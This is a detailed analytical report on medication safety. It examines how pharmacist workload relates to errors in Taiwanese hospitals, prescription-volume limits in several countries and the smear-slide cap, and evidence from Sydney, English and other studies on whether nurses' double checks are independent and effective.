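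In 2016–2018, each extra prescription a day was associated with 3.5% fewer corrections of slips, 1.4% fewer suggestions prompted by an alert, and 0.5% fewer suggestions not prompted by an alert, though the last difference could easily be zero. If the cause were a shortage of time, the order should be the opposite. In 2012–2015, the largest fall, 4.3%, was in suggestions prompted by an alert, which would fit with busy pharmacists dismissing alerts. But the pattern changes so much between periods that it doesn't strongly support any particular explanation.

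Shao and colleagues also report that busy pharmacists corrected more data-entry slips, and suggest that these are easy to spot even in a hurry. That estimate comes from the model for the whole study, but within each of the two periods, busier months had fewer such corrections, so the reported increase is probably not real.

Suggestions that doctors rejected fell the most, by 7.1% per extra prescription in the earlier period and 3.9% in the later one. Busy pharmacists may have raised fewer doubtful cases, which would mean they were checking less. They may also have raised just as many but recorded fewer of the rejected suggestions, in which case only the paperwork would have decreased.

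### Why busy months had fewer reported errors

Shao and colleagues call the 4% drop in dispensing errors for each extra prescription "deceptive". They think busy pharmacists reported fewer of their errors, rather than becoming more accurate under a heavier workload.

Each extra prescription was associated with 3.3% fewer reported errors in 2012–2015 but 0.9% more in 2016–2018. The hospitals had finished a major computer system upgrade by 2016, and the researchers suggest that this made reporting easier and brought the number of reported errors closer to the true number.

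Underreporting could explain why reports fell as workload rose in the earlier period. The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. If errors rose by 0.9% with each extra prescription throughout the study, a rough calculation shows that the reported share must have fallen by about 4% per extra prescription for reports to fall by 3.3%. Over a difference of six prescriptions a day, the share would fall by about a fifth. Pharmacists at the end of a long day could plausibly skip one in five reports that they would otherwise have filed. But nobody measured how many errors went unreported before or after the upgrade, so this explanation is consistent with the figures but still a guess.

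The evidence for the reversal is also weak. The 95% confidence interval for the later period runs from 1.0003 to 1.0169, so it barely excludes 1, the value for no effect. Shao and colleagues calculated it using generalized estimating equations, which allow for the similarity between months in the same hospital. This method needs many hospitals, and with two it usually gives intervals that are too narrow. The rise came from pharmacists supplying the wrong drug (1.5% more per extra prescription), while wrong amounts hardly changed (0.1%).

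We therefore can't safely conclude that heavier workloads caused more dispensing errors in Taiwan after 2016. The earlier period is more useful because its result is so hard to believe as a measure of actual errors. It suggests that reported errors can fall while pharmacists get busier, and hospital managers who watched only the reports would think things were going well.

### Thirteen errors at one hospital, one at the other

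The difference between the two hospitals is even larger. The first reported 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the second reported 1, though their pharmacists had almost the same workload (51 and 52 prescriptions a day) and used the same reporting system. The first hospital's rate of wrong-drug errors was about 20 times the second's.

A tenfold difference between two hospitals in the same organization is more likely to come from reporting than from better dispensing, though one hospital may have made fewer errors because it had more automatic dispensing machines or a safer layout. One pharmacy might record every mistake that a colleague catches before the medicine leaves, while another records only those that reach a patient. Even the higher rate is low compared with other studies. Gianutsos (2025), a course on workload law for American pharmacists, cites a review of 62 studies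 that found a dispensing error rate of 1.6%, or 160 per 10,000.

The first hospital contributed 366 of the 388 errors reported in an average month, so the results for dispensing errors are mostly about that hospital. If pharmacists there reported less when they were busy, the combined figures would reflect that, whatever happened at the other hospital.

The hospitals also paid pharmacists up to 100 New Taiwan dollars (about US$3.30) for each suggestion they reported. The 394 pharmacists reported 1,410 suggestions a month, so the average pharmacist could earn up to about US$12 a month this way. The payment makes pharmacists more likely to record their calls to doctors, but it may also encourage them to raise trivial points. Two pharmacists validated every report, which should have kept out invented ones.

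The hospitals told pharmacy directors to deduct points in performance reviews for dispensing errors that a pharmacist had failed to report. Directors could apply this penalty only if an error came to light in some other way, so pharmacists had little reason to report mistakes they thought no one else would discover. The pharmacists who validated the reports could confirm that a reported error was real, but they could not find unreported ones.

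Shao and colleagues consider under-reporting a minor problem because the trends in both kinds of report were consistent over time. But a pharmacy that reported one error in ten every year would also have a consistent trend. It is also hard to see how under-reporting could be both minor and large enough to reverse the relationship between workload and errors for four years.

The suggestions are probably a better guide to checking than the dispensing errors. Pharmacists are paid to record a suggestion when they notice a problem and contact the doctor, but they often don't know when they have made a dispensing error. A drop in suggestions can also mean that doctors have started to prescribe more carefully, so the count is useful only alongside some measure of how many faulty prescriptions came in.

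### Ten seconds for a routine order

Neither study measured how long pharmacists looked at each order. *The impact of drug order complexity on prospective medication order review* (Dakwa, Marshall and Chaffee, 2019) did so in an American teaching hospital, using software that recorded pharmacists' screens. The study sorted 90 orders into three levels of complexity, partly by whether the drug was on ISMP's list of high-alert medicines.

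Pharmacists spent an average of 8.0 seconds on simple orders, 23.7 seconds on moderately complex ones and 18.6 seconds on highly complex ones. The main analysis found no statistically significant differences, with only 30 orders in each group and a lot of variation within each group. An additional analysis found that highly complex orders took longer than simple ones. Dakwa and colleagues had expected all three kinds to take longer.

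*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, uses far more data but covers only ten common medicines. Pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals reviewed 13,404 orders for these medicines during a few days in April 2022. The median review took 10 seconds. It took 5 seconds for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and 15 seconds for bisacodyl, a laxative. A quarter of reviews took 4 seconds or less.

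Ojha and colleagues calculated these times from the gap between one verification and the next, or from when the pharmacist opened the list of waiting orders. The calculated time would be too short if the pharmacist had already studied the patient's record for another reason, and too long if the pharmacist had stopped to take a phone call.

At the usual speed of 10 seconds each, 400 orders take about 67 minutes, while an eight-hour shift allows 72 seconds for each order. A Houston pharmacist with more than 400 orders could therefore have finished them with hours to spare if there had been nothing else to do. Other work, such as phone calls, questions from nurses and orders that need investigation, probably limits hospital pharmacists. If so, the number of orders alone is a poor measure of how hurried a pharmacist is.

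The short review times also raise the question of whether pharmacists need to review every order. In Ojha and colleagues' study, 98% of orders went through unchanged. For some of the other 271, the pharmacist only altered the schedule or removed a duplicate. Ojha and colleagues argue that pharmacists now give equal importance to every order, which takes time from more valuable work. But an experienced pharmacist may need only 8 seconds to notice a laxative order that makes no sense for the patient. Neither study counted the errors that pharmacists missed, so they cannot show how useful a quick review is.

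### Limits on the number of prescriptions

Some governments have tried to prevent hurried checking with a number. The limits differ in whom they bind and how they count.

| Place | Limit | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 40 prescriptions per pharmacist per day | Law |
| Taiwan, medical centers | 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions per pharmacist per day | Standard for hospital accreditation |
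| Chicago, 2017 | 10 prescriptions per pharmacist per hour | City proposal |
| California, Ohio, Virginia | No maximum | Restrictions on employers' quotas |
| United States, cervical smears | 100 slides per person in 24 hours | Federal regulation |

Shao and colleagues describe Japan's figure as a legal maximum, citing a 2003 article on how Japan and the United States pay for prescriptions. In practice, it is a staffing rule that requires a pharmacy to have at least one pharmacist for every 40 prescriptions in its average daily volume, so an individual pharmacist can exceed 40 on a busy day. Prescriptions from eye, dental, and ear, nose and throat clinics each count as two-thirds of a prescription.

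Taiwan's figures are what the health ministry considers optimal when it accredits a large hospital. Shao and colleagues say the two hospitals exceeded them, with 52 prescriptions a day. An average of 52 exceeds the standard unless more than about 54% of the prescriptions were for outpatients. The hospitals had 5.5 million outpatient visits and 200,000 admissions a year, although each admission can produce many prescriptions.

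Neither number seems to come from a study showing that errors increase above that level. It also wouldn't make sense to copy them elsewhere. The average American pharmacy in Malone and colleagues' study handled 14.1 prescriptions per pharmacist hour, or about 113 in eight hours, but American technicians do much of the work that a Taiwanese pharmacist does alone.

In the United States, most action on pharmacist workload has been at the state level. Gianutsos reports that in 2017 Chicago's city council approved a limit of 10 prescriptions an hour, with at least 10 hours of technician time per 100 prescriptions. He cites a newspaper headline that describes the city only as "closer" to easing pharmacists' workload, so this may not have been the final vote. The proposal followed a Chicago Tribune investigation in which 52% of the pharmacies tested failed to warn a reporter about a dangerous pair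 of drugs. The test is good evidence that pharmacies miss interactions, but it does not show that they would miss fewer at 10 prescriptions an hour than at 12 or 15.

Illinois changed its pharmacy law in 2020 without setting a maximum number of prescriptions. The law limits pharmacy staff to 12 continuous hours a day and requires breaks for pharmacists. An employer that withholds a break must pay the pharmacist three times the hourly rate for that day.

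California, Virginia and Ohio have restricted quotas, which are fixed numbers or formulas that employers use to measure how many tasks a pharmacist performs, such as prescriptions filled or vaccines given. California prohibits chain pharmacies from setting them. Virginia banned production quotas through temporary emergency rules in late 2024, and Ohio's 2024 rules ban them for "ancillary services". These laws stop an employer from demanding a minimum number of prescriptions, but a pharmacist with a long queue can still check 30 an hour.

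California also allows the pharmacist on duty to close the pharmacy if there are too few staff to work safely. This lets someone who can see how difficult the day's prescriptions are decide what pace is too fast. But it assumes that pharmacists know when their checking has got worse. The students in Reilley and colleagues' experiment caught slightly fewer errors at the faster pace but did not find it any harder. A pharmacist may also worry that closing will upset their employer.

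Pharmacy chains opposed Ohio's rules. One wrote that the state should regulate "the practice of pharmacy rather than the business of pharmacy". Chain representatives said that targets such as short telephone waits measure quality and do not punish staff. Pharmacists disagree, and one told a reporter that her employer had reprimanded her for verifying too slowly, even though she had caught several serious mistakes.

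Slower work also makes patients wait longer for prescriptions. In response to complaints about delays, Ohio now requires pharmacies to fill most new prescriptions within three business days. A strict limit on volume would make that deadline harder to meet unless pharmacies hired more people. Laws on working conditions also depend on inspections, and California's pharmacy board has had trouble getting records from pharmacies that it suspects of violations.

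Supporters of a maximum hourly workload often cite the claim that errors increase above 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. Gianutsos repeats it and cites three sources, including Kistner and colleagues' study, which found no correlation between hourly volume and errors. He also cites a prominent researcher's figure of 24 an hour, which comes from a 2000 newspaper article. A trade group, the National Pharmacists Association, recommended a maximum of 15 an hour more than 30 years ago. The Maryland legislature received Ross's article as testimony in 2024. The article gives the Houston error rates per 100 shifts and does not correct for the number of orders.

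### The cap on cervical smear slides

The United States has a firm limit for another kind of checking, the screening of cervical smears. A screener looks at a slide of cells through a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. As with verification, most items are normal and the screener has to stay alert for the few that are not.

Federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. At the maximum, this averages 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit covers a person's combined work at all laboratories, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides. The regulations also prohibit laboratories from using 100 as a target, whereas a pharmacy quota would set a target.

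Congress acted after newspapers reported that laboratories were rushing screeners and paying them by the slide. The figure of 100 seems to be based more on professional custom than on any experiment on the speed at which screeners start to miss abnormal cells. In that respect it is no better founded than Japan's 40.

The smear rules also require each laboratory to set a personal limit for every screener, at or below 100, and to reconsider it at least every six months. To do so, the laboratory rechecks at least 10% of the smears that the screener called negative. The rechecker generally knows that the first person found nothing, so this is a primed check and may miss some of the same cells. Still, it gives the laboratory some evidence of what each screener misses. Neither the Houston nor the Taiwanese hospitals had such evidence for their pharmacists.

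Some laboratories first use a machine to scan each slide and pick out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at those areas and examines the whole slide if anything seems wrong. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these machines, tells laboratories to count a slide as half if the screener looked only at the selected areas, as one if the screener examined the whole slide without using the machine's selections, and as one and a half if the screener did both.

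Suppose a screener looks at the selected areas on 80 slides and then examines 20 of them in full. The 60 slides not examined in full count as 30, and the other 20 also count as 30. The total is 60, which leaves room for 40 full slides that day. A screener who never needed to examine a whole slide could screen 200, at about 2.4 minutes each.

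## A children's hospital where one mandated double check in a hundred was independent

Limits on prescriptions and smears are meant to give one checker enough time, whereas a double check adds a second checker. The most detailed study of what the second nurse does is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021). Observers watched nurses give medicines on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney.

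The hospital's policy required registered nurses to get an independent double check for all medicines except a select group, such as creams, vitamins, oral antibiotics and inhaled drugs. Enrolled nurses, who have less training and work under a registered nurse's direction, needed a double check for every dose. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and any liquid used to dilute it, the calculation, the preparation and the child's identity. Neither nurse was to tell the other any details before or during the check. The policy included a flow chart of who did what, so vague instructions probably don't explain what the observers found, though some nurses may never have read it.

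### How observers classified the checks

Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks. From April to September 2016, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., they chose nurses at random from those available and shadowed them, recording the drug, strength, dose and route on a handheld device. More than 95% of the nurses on the wards had agreed to take part. The observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

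The observers called a check independent only if the second nurse did every observable step without help from the first. These steps were comparing the medicine with the child's chart, checking the amount in the syringe, and checking the final preparation. The observers did not include the check of the child's identity. A check was primed if one nurse told the other what to find in at least one step, and incomplete if the nurses missed at least one step.

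This definition is strict. Suppose the second nurse in the earlier example calculates 240 mg herself, but her colleague has already told her the name of the drug. The observers would record a primed check, even though she would still catch the multiplication error. They would record the same for a nurse who merely glanced at the syringe and agreed. Westbrook and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the amount of priming made a difference.

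Researchers at a British children's hospital instead scored each step of the double check separately. According to Zhao and colleagues, nurses double-checked the dose calculation independently in fewer than a third of cases, which is low but far above 1%. Some of the primed checks in Sydney may also have included an independent calculation.

One observer served as the standard, and the researchers tested the others against that person until they mostly agreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree, was above 0.76 for the type of check and above 0.93 for the form of the medicine. Conversations are harder to classify than the form of a medicine, so the exact number of independent checks is uncertain. Even if the observers missed half of them, the true share would be only 2%.

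The observers had no access to the children's charts. A reviewer later compared the observers' notes with the charts without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose, so a reviewer who believed in double checks could not be more lenient with double-checked doses. Any departure from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except a dose given at the wrong time. The reviewer also rated how much harm each error could have done.

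### When the policy required a second nurse

The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%). Because so few checks were independent, the researchers combined them with the primed ones. They counted incomplete checks as single checks.

| | Required: single check | Required: double check | Optional: single check | Optional: double check |
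|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 231 | 3,332 | 1,161 | 416 |
| Doses with at least one error | 42.4% | 40.5% | 33.7% | 26.2% |
| Errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 | 37 | 29 |
| Doses with a potentially moderate or serious error | 13.4% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% |

The error rates are high partly because errors are defined broadly. Preparing a drug differently from the manufacturer's instructions counts as an error, even if the nurse gives the right amount of the right drug. Some doses had several errors.

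Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and working conditions, including experience and interruptions. The odds ratio was 0.89 for an error (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21) and 0.86 for potential severity (0.65 to 1.15). The odds of an error are the share of doses with an error divided by the share without one, so an odds ratio of 0.89 corresponds to a change from 42.4% of doses to 39.6%. The ends of the interval correspond to about 32% and 47%.

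The paper concludes that mandatory double-checking "conferred no additional safety benefit". The interval supports a weaker claim, because it is consistent with anything from a second nurse preventing nearly a quarter of the faulty doses to a small increase in errors. The comparison includes only 231 single-checked doses, and up to 104 of those had an incomplete double check, so a second nurse may have partly checked them.

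The figures also give a rough estimate of how much the second check depended on the first. If the two groups of doses were otherwise alike, the share of faulty doses left after the second check is the probability that the second nurse missed what the first had missed. That probability is about 93% here (39.6 divided by 42.4), compared with 10% in the multiplication argument, and 76% at the most favourable end of the interval.

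The second nurse's attention does not explain all of that gap. The reviewer counted wrong infusion rates as errors, but the paper's summary of what the second nurse had to verify does not mention the rate. The first nurse may also take less care because she expects a colleague to check, an effect called *social loafing*. Finally, nurses may have skipped the second check mostly for doses they found easy. The single-checked doses would then have had fewer errors to begin with, which would hide some of the benefit of the second check.

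Nurses omitted or left unfinished 7.0% of required checks on weekdays and 4.6% at weekends, which fits Westbrook and colleagues' suggestion that lack of time gets in the way. The paper also describes nurses using electronic charts as 28% less likely to double-check, but that figure is a reduction in odds. In the raw data, nurses double-checked 93.0% of the doses that required it on wards with electronic charts and 94.3% on wards with paper ones. The difference was much larger when checks were optional, at 21% with electronic charts and 32% with paper. Electronic charts required both nurses to log in and sign, which takes longer than signing on paper.

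### When nurses chose to ask

The policy let nurses choose whether to double-check 1,577 of the doses. They double-checked 416 (26.4%), only seven of them independently. The double-checked doses had fewer errors than the single-checked ones (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95), and their errors had lower potential severity (odds ratio 0.75, 0.57 to 0.99).

The lower severity among double-checked doses seems to come entirely from fewer minor errors. Of the double-checked doses, 18.8% had only errors with minor potential for harm, compared with 27.1% of the single-checked ones. Potentially moderate or serious errors were slightly more common in the double-checked doses (7.5% versus 6.6%). The study's model estimates a single odds ratio for a scale that runs from no error, through minor errors, to moderate or worse, so a drop in minor errors alone can lower the odds ratio.

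The fall was also confined to dose errors, which occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 per 100 single-checked doses. Other errors combined were more common in the double-checked group, at about 12 per 100 doses compared with 8.

If the optional checks did better only because careful nurses asked for more of them, those nurses should have made fewer mistakes of every kind, and they did not. The researchers allowed for similarities among doses given by the same nurse, but comparing each nurse's double-checked doses only with that nurse's own single-checked doses would have been a better test.

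The double-checked doses might also have involved different drugs. Of these doses, 81% were oral, compared with 86% of the others. Even if every dose error involved an oral medicine, that difference would reduce dose errors only from 29.0 to about 27 per 100, not to the observed 17.3. But oral medicines include both vitamins and antibiotics, and the model did not adjust for the particular drug. If nurses asked for checks mainly on medicines with simple doses, the checks would look more effective than they were.

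Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses asked for a check when they were unsure. Those with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask, and those with five to ten years had 62% lower odds of asking. If nurses asked about the hardest doses, those doses would have had more errors than average without a check, and 0.71 would understate the benefit. A nurse who says she is worried about a dose also gives her colleague something specific to look for, which might help even when the check is primed.

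This explanation does not fit all the evidence, because nurses with 25 or more years' experience asked nearly as often as the newest ones and are unlikely to have been as unsure. The researchers also mention that nurses often prepare several medicines together and may apply the same process to all of them. If so, a nurse might double-check a child's vitamins because a colleague had come to check the antibiotic infusion.

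These results are weak evidence that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones do not. The intervals around 0.89 and 0.71 overlap for most of their length, and a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.3. A gap of this size would be fairly common even if second checks worked equally well in both groups.

### Sixteen nursing shifts a day

Observers timed 803 double checks, which took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each. Checks of intravenous medicines averaged 7.9 minutes and the rest averaged 5.5. The overall average comes to 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the first nurse's time or the time spent looking for a colleague. An earlier study on a geriatric ward estimated that moving to single checks would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses.

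The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and the policy required double checks for 69.3% of them. Those checks take about 133 hours a day, or between 16 and 17 eight-hour shifts. Westbrook and colleagues estimate the cost at A$7,344 a day, or about A$2.7 million a year, and describe the figures as broad indications because they timed only some of the checks.

Whether this is too much depends on how many errors the checks prevent. If the odds ratio of 0.89 is right, and the single-checked doses show what would happen without a second nurse, the checks prevented errors in about 35 doses a day, at nearly four hours of nursing time each. At the favourable end of the interval, they prevented errors in about 125 doses a day, at about an hour each, and at the other end they prevented none. Most of these errors could have done only minor harm. A manager might reasonably decide to spend the time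 on something else, but the study does not show that the checks achieve nothing.

### What 36 independent checks can show

The study does not measure the effect of independent checks. Suppose 40% of doses would normally have an error and an independent check reduced this to 30%. Among the 36 independently checked doses, about 11 would have errors instead of 14, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Combining these checks with the 3,296 primed ones does not help, because the primed checks make up 99% of the total. Westbrook and colleagues say the value of independent checks remains unknown and call for a randomised trial in several hospitals.

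The nurses also knew they were being observed. Westbrook and colleagues argue that this may have made them follow the policy more closely and so exaggerated the benefit of double-checking. If so, fewer than 1% of mandated double checks may be independent on an ordinary day. But nurses checking alone may also have taken more care while observed, which would leave fewer errors for a second nurse to prevent and make double checks look less useful. Nurses had months to get used to the observers, so either effect was probably strongest at the beginning.

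The reviewer compared each dose with the order, so the study would not have counted an error that a second nurse prevented by noticing a faulty order and persuading the doctor to change it. Nobody measured whether any child was harmed, and observers did not work overnight, when wards have fewer staff.

Zhao and colleagues gave the study 9 out of 10 for quality, but that score does not settle these questions. The checklist they used covers points such as reliable measurement and clear reporting, but not whether the double-checked and single-checked doses were alike in other ways, which matters most for deciding whether the second check made a difference.

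### Replies to the study

The main published criticism, Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), argued that a rule covering 69.3% of doses probably made the checks perfunctory, and therefore doubted that the results apply to hospitals with narrower rules. The column usually advises requiring double checks only for a few high-alert medicines or for situations where errors are very likely, such as those involving calculations.

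The results may not apply everywhere. Two-thirds of the doses that required a double check were oral, and a nurse who does many such checks a day may stop thinking about them. But the study did not compare nurses who did many checks with nurses who did few, so it did not test whether nurses would check better if they had fewer checks to do.

The Sydney policy was also much broader than ISMP advises. ISMP's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* favours selective use of double checks and does not recommend them for all children, so the study is poor evidence against ISMP's approach.

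Westbrook and colleagues nevertheless dispute ISMP's 2019 statement that there was "enough evidence" that judicious independent checks are worth the effort. Their case rests partly on an earlier review by Koyama, Westbrook and others, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. Only three of its 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks, and only one of three good-quality studies found fewer errors with double checks. ISMP had already replied to that review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreeing that high-quality studies were lacking but still supporting judicious use.

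### From caution to a call for abolition

Westbrook's advice has changed. After the study came out, she said in Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* that pharmacists should keep following recommendations for independent double checks until there was more evidence. She thought this could be particularly relevant to dispensing controlled drugs and packing patients' medicines into dose-by-dose containers. By May 2026, in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) was calling for hospitals to rely more on single checks and let nurses decide when to ask for a second. She and her colleagues have formed a coalition of children's hospitals, policymakers, clinicians and consumers to help phase out mandatory double checks.

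According to the article, large studies have "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" of double-checking as nurses actually do it. The 2020 paper can't support a claim that strong, because the Sydney confidence interval allows for a worthwhile benefit and the optional checks were linked to fewer errors.

The reported costs have also grown. Westbrook writes that second checks in one children's hospital, which gave more than 3,000 doses a day, took about 300 nursing hours a day and cost about $4.5 million a year. She credits these figures to the Sydney paper, which reports 1,800 doses, 133 hours and A$2.7 million. Her figures also don't fit the paper's pay rate of A$55.21 an hour, at which 300 hours a day would cost about A$6 million a year. The paper's figures are safer to use.

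Studies of hospitals that have dropped mandatory double checks offer some support for her position. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. Deaths and length of stay depend on so much else that they would probably not show a modest rise in medication errors. The error count is more relevant, but the article does not say how the unit collected it, and voluntary reports would miss most errors.

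A cancer centre in Singapore also dropped its mandatory checks after an attempt to make them independent had failed and staff had come to see them as a "ritualistic chant". It had six to eight reported errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. Westbrook and colleagues caution that these numbers come from incident reports and are hard to interpret.

IVTeam's *Medication administration errors in children* summarises the group's 2024 paper on the same 298 Sydney nurses. The paper recommended concentrating on intravenous medicines and improving nurses' working environments, including the design of their medication technology.

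The group also ran a simulation trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), in which independent double checks caught 77.7% of planted errors and single checks caught 66.3%. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better with independent double checks than with single checks. The participating nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

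## Why nurses check together or defer to the first checker

The Sydney nurses worked under a detailed policy, yet only about 1% of their mandated double checks were independent. Researchers who watched and interviewed nurses in other hospitals found similar habits, and some asked the nurses why.

### Two signatures on three English wards

Adam Sutherland, a children's pharmacist with more than 20 years' experience, spent 230 hours on three children's wards in the north of England between October 2020 and May 2022, watching people work and talking to them as they did so. His ethnography, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, describes their everyday work.

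The hospitals required two nurses to check most medicines independently against the prescription, but Sutherland saw very few independent checks. The nurses talked each other through the work. One described a typical exchange: "people show you the bottle and go, that's paracetamol, I want 3ml". The colleague then says yes or no, and can do so without looking at the child's chart.

Two registered nurses had to sign for each dose, and Sutherland and colleagues think checking together developed as a practical way to get the second signature. Nurses said they had too few staff and too little time to check independently, and some thought doing so was unnecessary for many medicines.

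The rooms for preparing medicines were also too small, and in one of them a computer on a trolley took up as much space as a person. So nurses prepared most medicines at the nurses' station, among alarms, doorbells and parents' questions.

Each hospital had a list of medicines that one nurse could check alone, but nurses found the lists illogical. For example, one nurse could check a salbutamol inhaler, but two were needed if it came with a yellow spacer, a tube that helps a small child breathe in the drug. Staff who can't see the reason for a rule are probably more likely to treat it as a formality.

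One hospital had introduced barcode scanning partly to enforce the second check. The wristband printers often failed, staff took the laptops for other jobs, and spilled liquid medicine made labels unreadable. One nurse said struggling with the barcode would delay the child's care, so she would override it and sign by hand. A pharmacy manager thought a system in that state should be scrapped, but said some ward managers liked having the data.

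Sutherland was the only observer, and he did not count the checks, so the study can't show how common each habit was. Its strength is that nurses explained their habits while working, so they had less need to rely on memory.

### Fifteen steps at a hospital in Derby

For his doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children*, Alsulami (2013) observed nurses giving 2,000 doses to 876 children at the Derbyshire Children's Hospital, which required two nurses to check every medicine. He recorded whether both nurses completed each of 11 steps, plus four more for intravenous drugs.

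In Alsulami's study, only the dose calculation had to be independent. The two nurses were supposed to calculate the dose separately and then compare answers, which they did for 591 doses (30%). For the other steps, both nurses had to check but could do so side by side, and most of these steps had rates of 90% or more. The Sydney observers required independence at every step they could see, which is one reason their figure is so much lower. An American patient-safety website describes the journal version, *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014), as showing that nurses independently double-checked only 30% of drug administrations. This overstates how often they did so, because the 30% refers to the calculation alone.

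It could also be too low for the calculation, because an observer can't see mental arithmetic. Alsulami wrote that separate calculation was often "not obviously performed". About 62% of the doses were common painkillers such as paracetamol, and an experienced nurse might recognise the right dose without appearing to calculate anything.

Alsulami found no dosing errors in the 2,000 doses, so the missing calculations had no visible effect. But dose errors were common in Sydney. The Derby medicines may have been simpler, and one person recording up to 15 steps for each dose may also have missed some errors.

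| Step (both nurses) | All doses | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the dose separately | 30% | 25% | 48% |
| Check the amount measured | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Are present when the child gets the medicine | 83% | 87% | 68% |
| Check the speed of an intravenous injection | 71% | 66% | 77% |

Nurses calculated doses separately nearly twice as often at weekends. Alsulami suggests that they had fewer interruptions then, but he did not count interruptions, and the drugs were different. Intravenous medicines made up 32% of weekend doses and 11% of weekday ones. If nurses calculated every intravenous dose separately and treated other medicines the same way all week, the change in drugs alone would raise the rate from 25% to about 43%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the weekend result may have little to do with interruptions. Fewer interruptions would also not explain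 why the second nurse came to the bedside less often at weekends.

### No second nurse free, and too many interruptions

Alsulami then sent a questionnaire to the nurses at the same hospital, and 48 of 119 returned it. Of those, 40 blamed staff shortages and workload for weak double-checking, 41 blamed interruptions, and 31 said a second person was often not available. Nurses who felt strongly about double-checking may have been more likely to reply.

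Observations support the complaint about a missing second nurse. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of double-checking, including one by Manias and colleagues of 12 newly qualified nurses in Australia. In the medication room, where other nurses had already gathered, these nurses double-checked 97% of the medicines that required it, but at the bedside they double-checked only 80%. In Derby, too, the second nurse was more likely to check the measured dose than to go to the child.

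A shortage of nurses can also turn an independent check into a joint one. A nurse who has left her own patients to help may only have time to look at the syringe and listen to her colleague's explanation. To check independently, she would have to read the order and calculate the dose herself while her colleague waited.

The evidence on interruptions comes mostly from nurses' own reports. In the Derby questionnaire, 15 nurses found double-checking easier at night because fewer people disturbed them. But 45 saw no difference between weekdays and weekends, where Alsulami had just observed substantial differences, so nurses may not judge reliably when they check well. At one English hospital, managers promoted red aprons to signal that a nurse was busy with medicines, but on the days Sutherland visited, staff were generally using the boxes of aprons to prop up a laptop.

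### Familiar drugs

An English nurse told Sutherland that a dose had not changed in the three shifts she had been giving it: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In another study in Zhao's review, van Stralen and colleagues interviewed Dutch nurses, who were also less likely to ask for a second check of a medicine they gave often or had recently given. These nurses asked more often when a calculation was difficult or a mistake could do serious harm. Gill and colleagues found that Australian nurses took more care with younger children and with drugs they considered dangerous.

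This reasoning is partly sound. If several nurses have already checked an order, another review is less likely to find a mistake in it. But someone has to choose the bottle and fill the syringe again for every dose, and checks of earlier doses can't catch a new mistake in those steps.

The earlier checks may also be less reliable than they seem. Suppose the first two nurses worked from a wrong weight on the chart. Nurses on each later shift see that the dose has not changed and take this as a sign that it is right. By Friday a dozen nurses may have signed for it, all relying on the same wrong weight.

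### Not wanting to question a colleague

In *Double checking medicines*, Armitage (2008) reports that health professionals described four problems with double checks: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. The data came from 991 drug error reports and 40 interviews, in which 34 people talked about double-checking at length. The four problems are the interviewees' own explanations, so they show what staff believe goes wrong but not how often it does.

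Deference can affect a check at two points. First, a junior nurse may hesitate to ask a senior colleague to check her work. Dickinson and colleagues, also in Zhao's review, found this at a children's hospital in New Zealand, where junior nurses worried about annoying senior nurses or seeming to question their expertise. Second, a junior nurse checking a senior colleague's work may notice a figure that looks wrong but say nothing. This second case is more dangerous. It is also harder to study, because an observer sees only a nurse who agrees.

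Less experienced nurses asked for more checks in Sydney and in the Dutch study. But in a Japanese survey of 1,015 nurses by Nakamura and colleagues, nurses with a year or less of experience who had never done a blood transfusion were less likely to ask someone to come to the bedside for one. They may have been shy or may not have known that the procedure needed two people.

Trust has a similar effect. The Australian nurses told Gill and colleagues that they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurse. This makes sense for one dose, but it means a respected nurse gets the weakest checks, even when she is tired and misreads a label.

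### Relying on the other nurse and on the signature

The reduced responsibility that Armitage's interviewees described is much the same as social loafing. It is hard to distinguish from haste or trust on a ward, and the better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell some people that they share a task.

Repetition may have the same result without any conscious decision. Toft, a British professor who has written about verbal checks, argues that people who repeat them constantly under pressure can slip into "involuntary automaticity", in which they give the expected answer without thinking. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* gives an example, based on Armitage's work, in which two people stand together and one reads out each item while the other nods.

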